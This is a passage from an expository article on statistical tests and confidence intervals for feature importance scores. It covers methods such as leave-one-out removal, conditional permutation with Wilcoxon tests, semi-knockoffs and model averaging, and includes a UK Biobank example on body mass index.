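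Even when the population score is above zero, the interval is reliable only if the models improve quickly as the training set size n grows. Williamson and colleagues assume that a model's typical prediction error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), so that 16 times as much data more than halves it. Paillard and colleagues doubt that flexible learners meet this condition. Unless the problem has a simpler underlying structure, a neural network's error with d features typically shrinks more slowly than n^(−1/(d+2)), so with 20 features, halving it would take more than four million times as much data.

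### Repairs

To handle scores of zero, Williamson and colleagues measure the two risks on separate parts of the data. The risks then vary independently, so the variation in their difference no longer disappears when the two models agree. But the comparison becomes much noisier. In the running example, with 1,000 test cases and perfect models, the standard error rises from 0.04 to 0.11. In a simulation with 100 features by Reyero Lobo and colleagues, this version detected few of the relevant features and needed a large sample to keep the false positive rate at the intended 5%.

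A second repair widens the interval by c/√n, where c is a constant such as the standard deviation of the target. The extra width guards against false positives but hides weak effects. Reyero Lobo and colleagues applied a milder correction to breast cancer data and found no important features.

They also propose the Wilcoxon test, which doesn't assume that the changes in loss are normally distributed. It ranks the cases by the size of the change in loss, then checks whether increases and decreases are balanced. They apply it to conditional permutation by comparing each case's loss before and after the feature's value is replaced. If the feature is useless and the replacements follow exactly the right distribution, the original and replacement values are interchangeable, so the loss is as likely to rise as to fall. If the distribution is estimated, the false positive rate can exceed the intended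 level by at most the total variation distance between the estimated and true distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If that distance is 0.02, a 5% test has a false positive rate of at most 7%.

On the breast cancer data, this test identified important features while controlling false positives. Reyero Lobo and colleagues checked that control by adding an artificial useless feature. The method also benefits from the earlier result, called double robustness, that a useless feature scores zero if either of the method's two models is accurate. In a simulation with 50 features and strong interactions, leave-one-out scores for a useless feature varied more than conditional permutation scores, even though the replacement model was only a lasso.

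The generalised covariance measure (GCM) tests feature j without comparing losses. It predicts both the target and feature j from all the other features, then checks whether the two sets of residuals are correlated. The product of the residuals still varies from case to case when feature j is useless, so the usual normal approximation works.

Zheng and Raskutti (2025), in *Comparing Model-agnostic Feature Selection Methods through Relative Efficiency*, prove that in linear models GCM always has less random variation, relative to its average value, than leave-one-out removal. For two normal features with variance 1, the number of cases that removal needs, divided by the number that GCM needs for the same relative precision, is

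(4σ²/b² + 2(1 − r²)) / (σ²/b² + 2(1 − r²)),

where b is the feature's coefficient. In the running example the ratio is 2.7, and it approaches 4 as the noise grows.

However, GCM can miss a relationship completely. If X is standard normal and Y = X² + noise, GCM gives zero, although the leave-one-out score is 2.00. GCM also measures a covariance instead of a loss in predictive performance, so it can replace the test of whether a feature matters but not the score itself.

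### Using every case for both training and testing

With sample splitting, each case kept for testing leaves one fewer for training the model. Minipatch ensembles, which the earlier LOCO-MP method uses, avoid this trade-off because each small model trains on only a few cases and features. For each case, the analyst averages the predictions of the models trained without that case, then repeats the average using only those also trained without feature j. The difference in loss between the two averages contributes to the score of j.

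Random patches work poorly when few features matter. With 500 features, five of them relevant, and about 24 features per patch, 78% of the patches contain no relevant feature. In *LOCO-AdaMP*, Cheng and Zheng (2026) therefore train the ensemble in several rounds and choose high-scoring features more often in the next round. This complicates the statistics because every case helps determine which features later models use, including models not trained on that case. Cheng and Zheng prove that the confidence intervals still become accurate as the sample grows, if the learner is stable enough and the ensemble is large enough.

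One study tested a leave-one-out method on brain tissue from 507 people, using the activity of 86 genes to predict a cognition score. The method's test error was about 20% to 30% lower than that of the other leave-one-out methods. It selected the same two genes in all ten random splits of the data, while ordinary sample splitting selected any given gene in at most four.

As with LOCO-MP, the scores describe only this ensemble. The reduced ensemble also keeps the sampling probabilities learned while feature j was available, so a substitute for j that was rarely sampled before is still rarely sampled after j is removed. This may make j look harder to replace than it would if the whole procedure ran again without j.

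Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial (2026), in *Semi-knockoffs*, avoid the split in another way. A model has already adapted to its training cases, so comparing its loss on those cases with its loss on altered ones is unfair. Semi-knockoffs compare two altered versions instead:

1. Predict feature j from the other features, and add a shuffled residual.
2. Predict feature j from the other features and the target, and add a shuffled residual.
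3. Feed each version to the trained model, and compare the losses with a Wilcoxon test.

If j adds no information about the target, knowing the target doesn't help to predict j, so the two versions have the same distribution. If j is informative, the second version preserves more of j's relationship with the target and usually gives a lower loss. In the running example, the best model has an expected loss of 1.72 with the first version and 1.00 with the second, which is also its expected loss on the original data.

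In one simulation, with 300 cases and 50 features, a single feature determined the target and a useless feature was closely correlated with it. A variant of semi-knockoffs that used five shuffles detected the relevant feature more often than any other method tested. The guarantee against false positives is exact only if the analyst knows the true average of feature j given the other variables. When that average is estimated, Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that the two loss distributions converge, but their argument that the test remains valid relies partly on a conjecture.

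### Equally good models that rely on different features

More data and better tests do not remove every disagreement between models. In the running example, two other models come close to the best one:

| Model | Risk | Permutation score of X1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5·X1 + 1.4·X2 | 1.09 | 0.68 |
| X1 + X2 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.5·X1 + 0.6·X2 | 1.09 | 3.96 |

The first and last models predict equally well, but one relies on X1 almost six times as much as the other.

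Fisher, Rudin and Dominici propose reporting the range of reliance across all the models in a class that predict well enough, which they call model class reliance. Suppose the analyst accepts any linear model with a risk of up to 1.36. The range for X1 then starts at zero, because the accepted models include 1.8·X2, which doesn't use X1. It reaches at least 6.48, the score for 1.8·X1. A high minimum would mean that every good model in the class relies heavily on the feature. The range depends on how much extra risk the analyst accepts, and Paillard and colleagues note that computing the full set of good models has been possible only for simple model classes.

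Leave-one-out scores are less sensitive to this problem because they depend on a model's risk, not on how the model reaches its predictions. If the best model without X1 has a risk of 1.36, both models with a risk of 1.09 give X1 the same score of 0.27, which is below the true score of 0.36.

### Averaging models instead of scores

An analyst with several good models can compute feature importance scores for each one and average the scores, or average the models' predictions and compute scores for the combined model. Earlier research mostly recommended averaging the scores. Paillard and colleagues show that averaging the models usually gives more accurate scores for leave-one-out removal and SAGE.

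The models 1.8·X1 and 1.8·X2 each have a risk of 1.36. The best model without X1 also has a risk of 1.36, so X1's leave-one-out score is zero for both models, and the average of the two scores is zero too. Averaging the models' predictions instead gives 0.9·X1 + 0.9·X2, which has a risk of 1.04. The score of X1 is then 0.32, close to the true 0.36.

Averaging scores reduces their random variation but leaves the models' average excess risk unchanged. Averaging predictions reduces the excess risk itself. For B models whose outputs have a correlation of ρ with one another, Paillard and colleagues show that under squared error

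error after averaging models ≈ (error after averaging scores) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/B),

apart from test-set error. With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, the error falls by 45%. With a correlation of 0.9, it falls by only 9%, so the models need to differ. The formula also assumes that any systematic error is the same with and without the feature. It would not hold for a learner that could represent the relationship with one set of features but not the other.

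In tests on three simulated data sets with 512 cases and 20 features, leave-one-out scores were more accurate, and separated relevant from irrelevant features better, when they were computed from averaged neural networks than when they were computed for each network and then averaged. The choice made almost no difference for conditional permutation, which compares one model with itself.

Paillard and colleagues also used data from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, to predict body mass index from 2,922 blood proteins in 46,382 people. They kept the 50 proteins with the strongest individual linear associations, a form of best-first screening, and then trained ten LightGBM models with different settings on resampled data. The ten models combined explained 62% of the variance, compared with an average of 54% for the individual models.

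Both approaches gave high leave-one-out scores to leptin, a hormone that fat cells release, and to other proteins with known links to obesity. Only the combined model clearly identified IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2, two proteins involved in regulating growth and insulin; when Paillard and colleagues averaged the individual scores, the error bars for both largely overlapped zero. Earlier research links IGFBP-2 to protection against obesity, which makes the finding plausible, but nobody knows the true scores in these data. The ten models also had very different settings, with learning rates from 0.01 to 1. Some of them probably predicted poorly, which would make averaging look worse than it would with ten well-tuned models.
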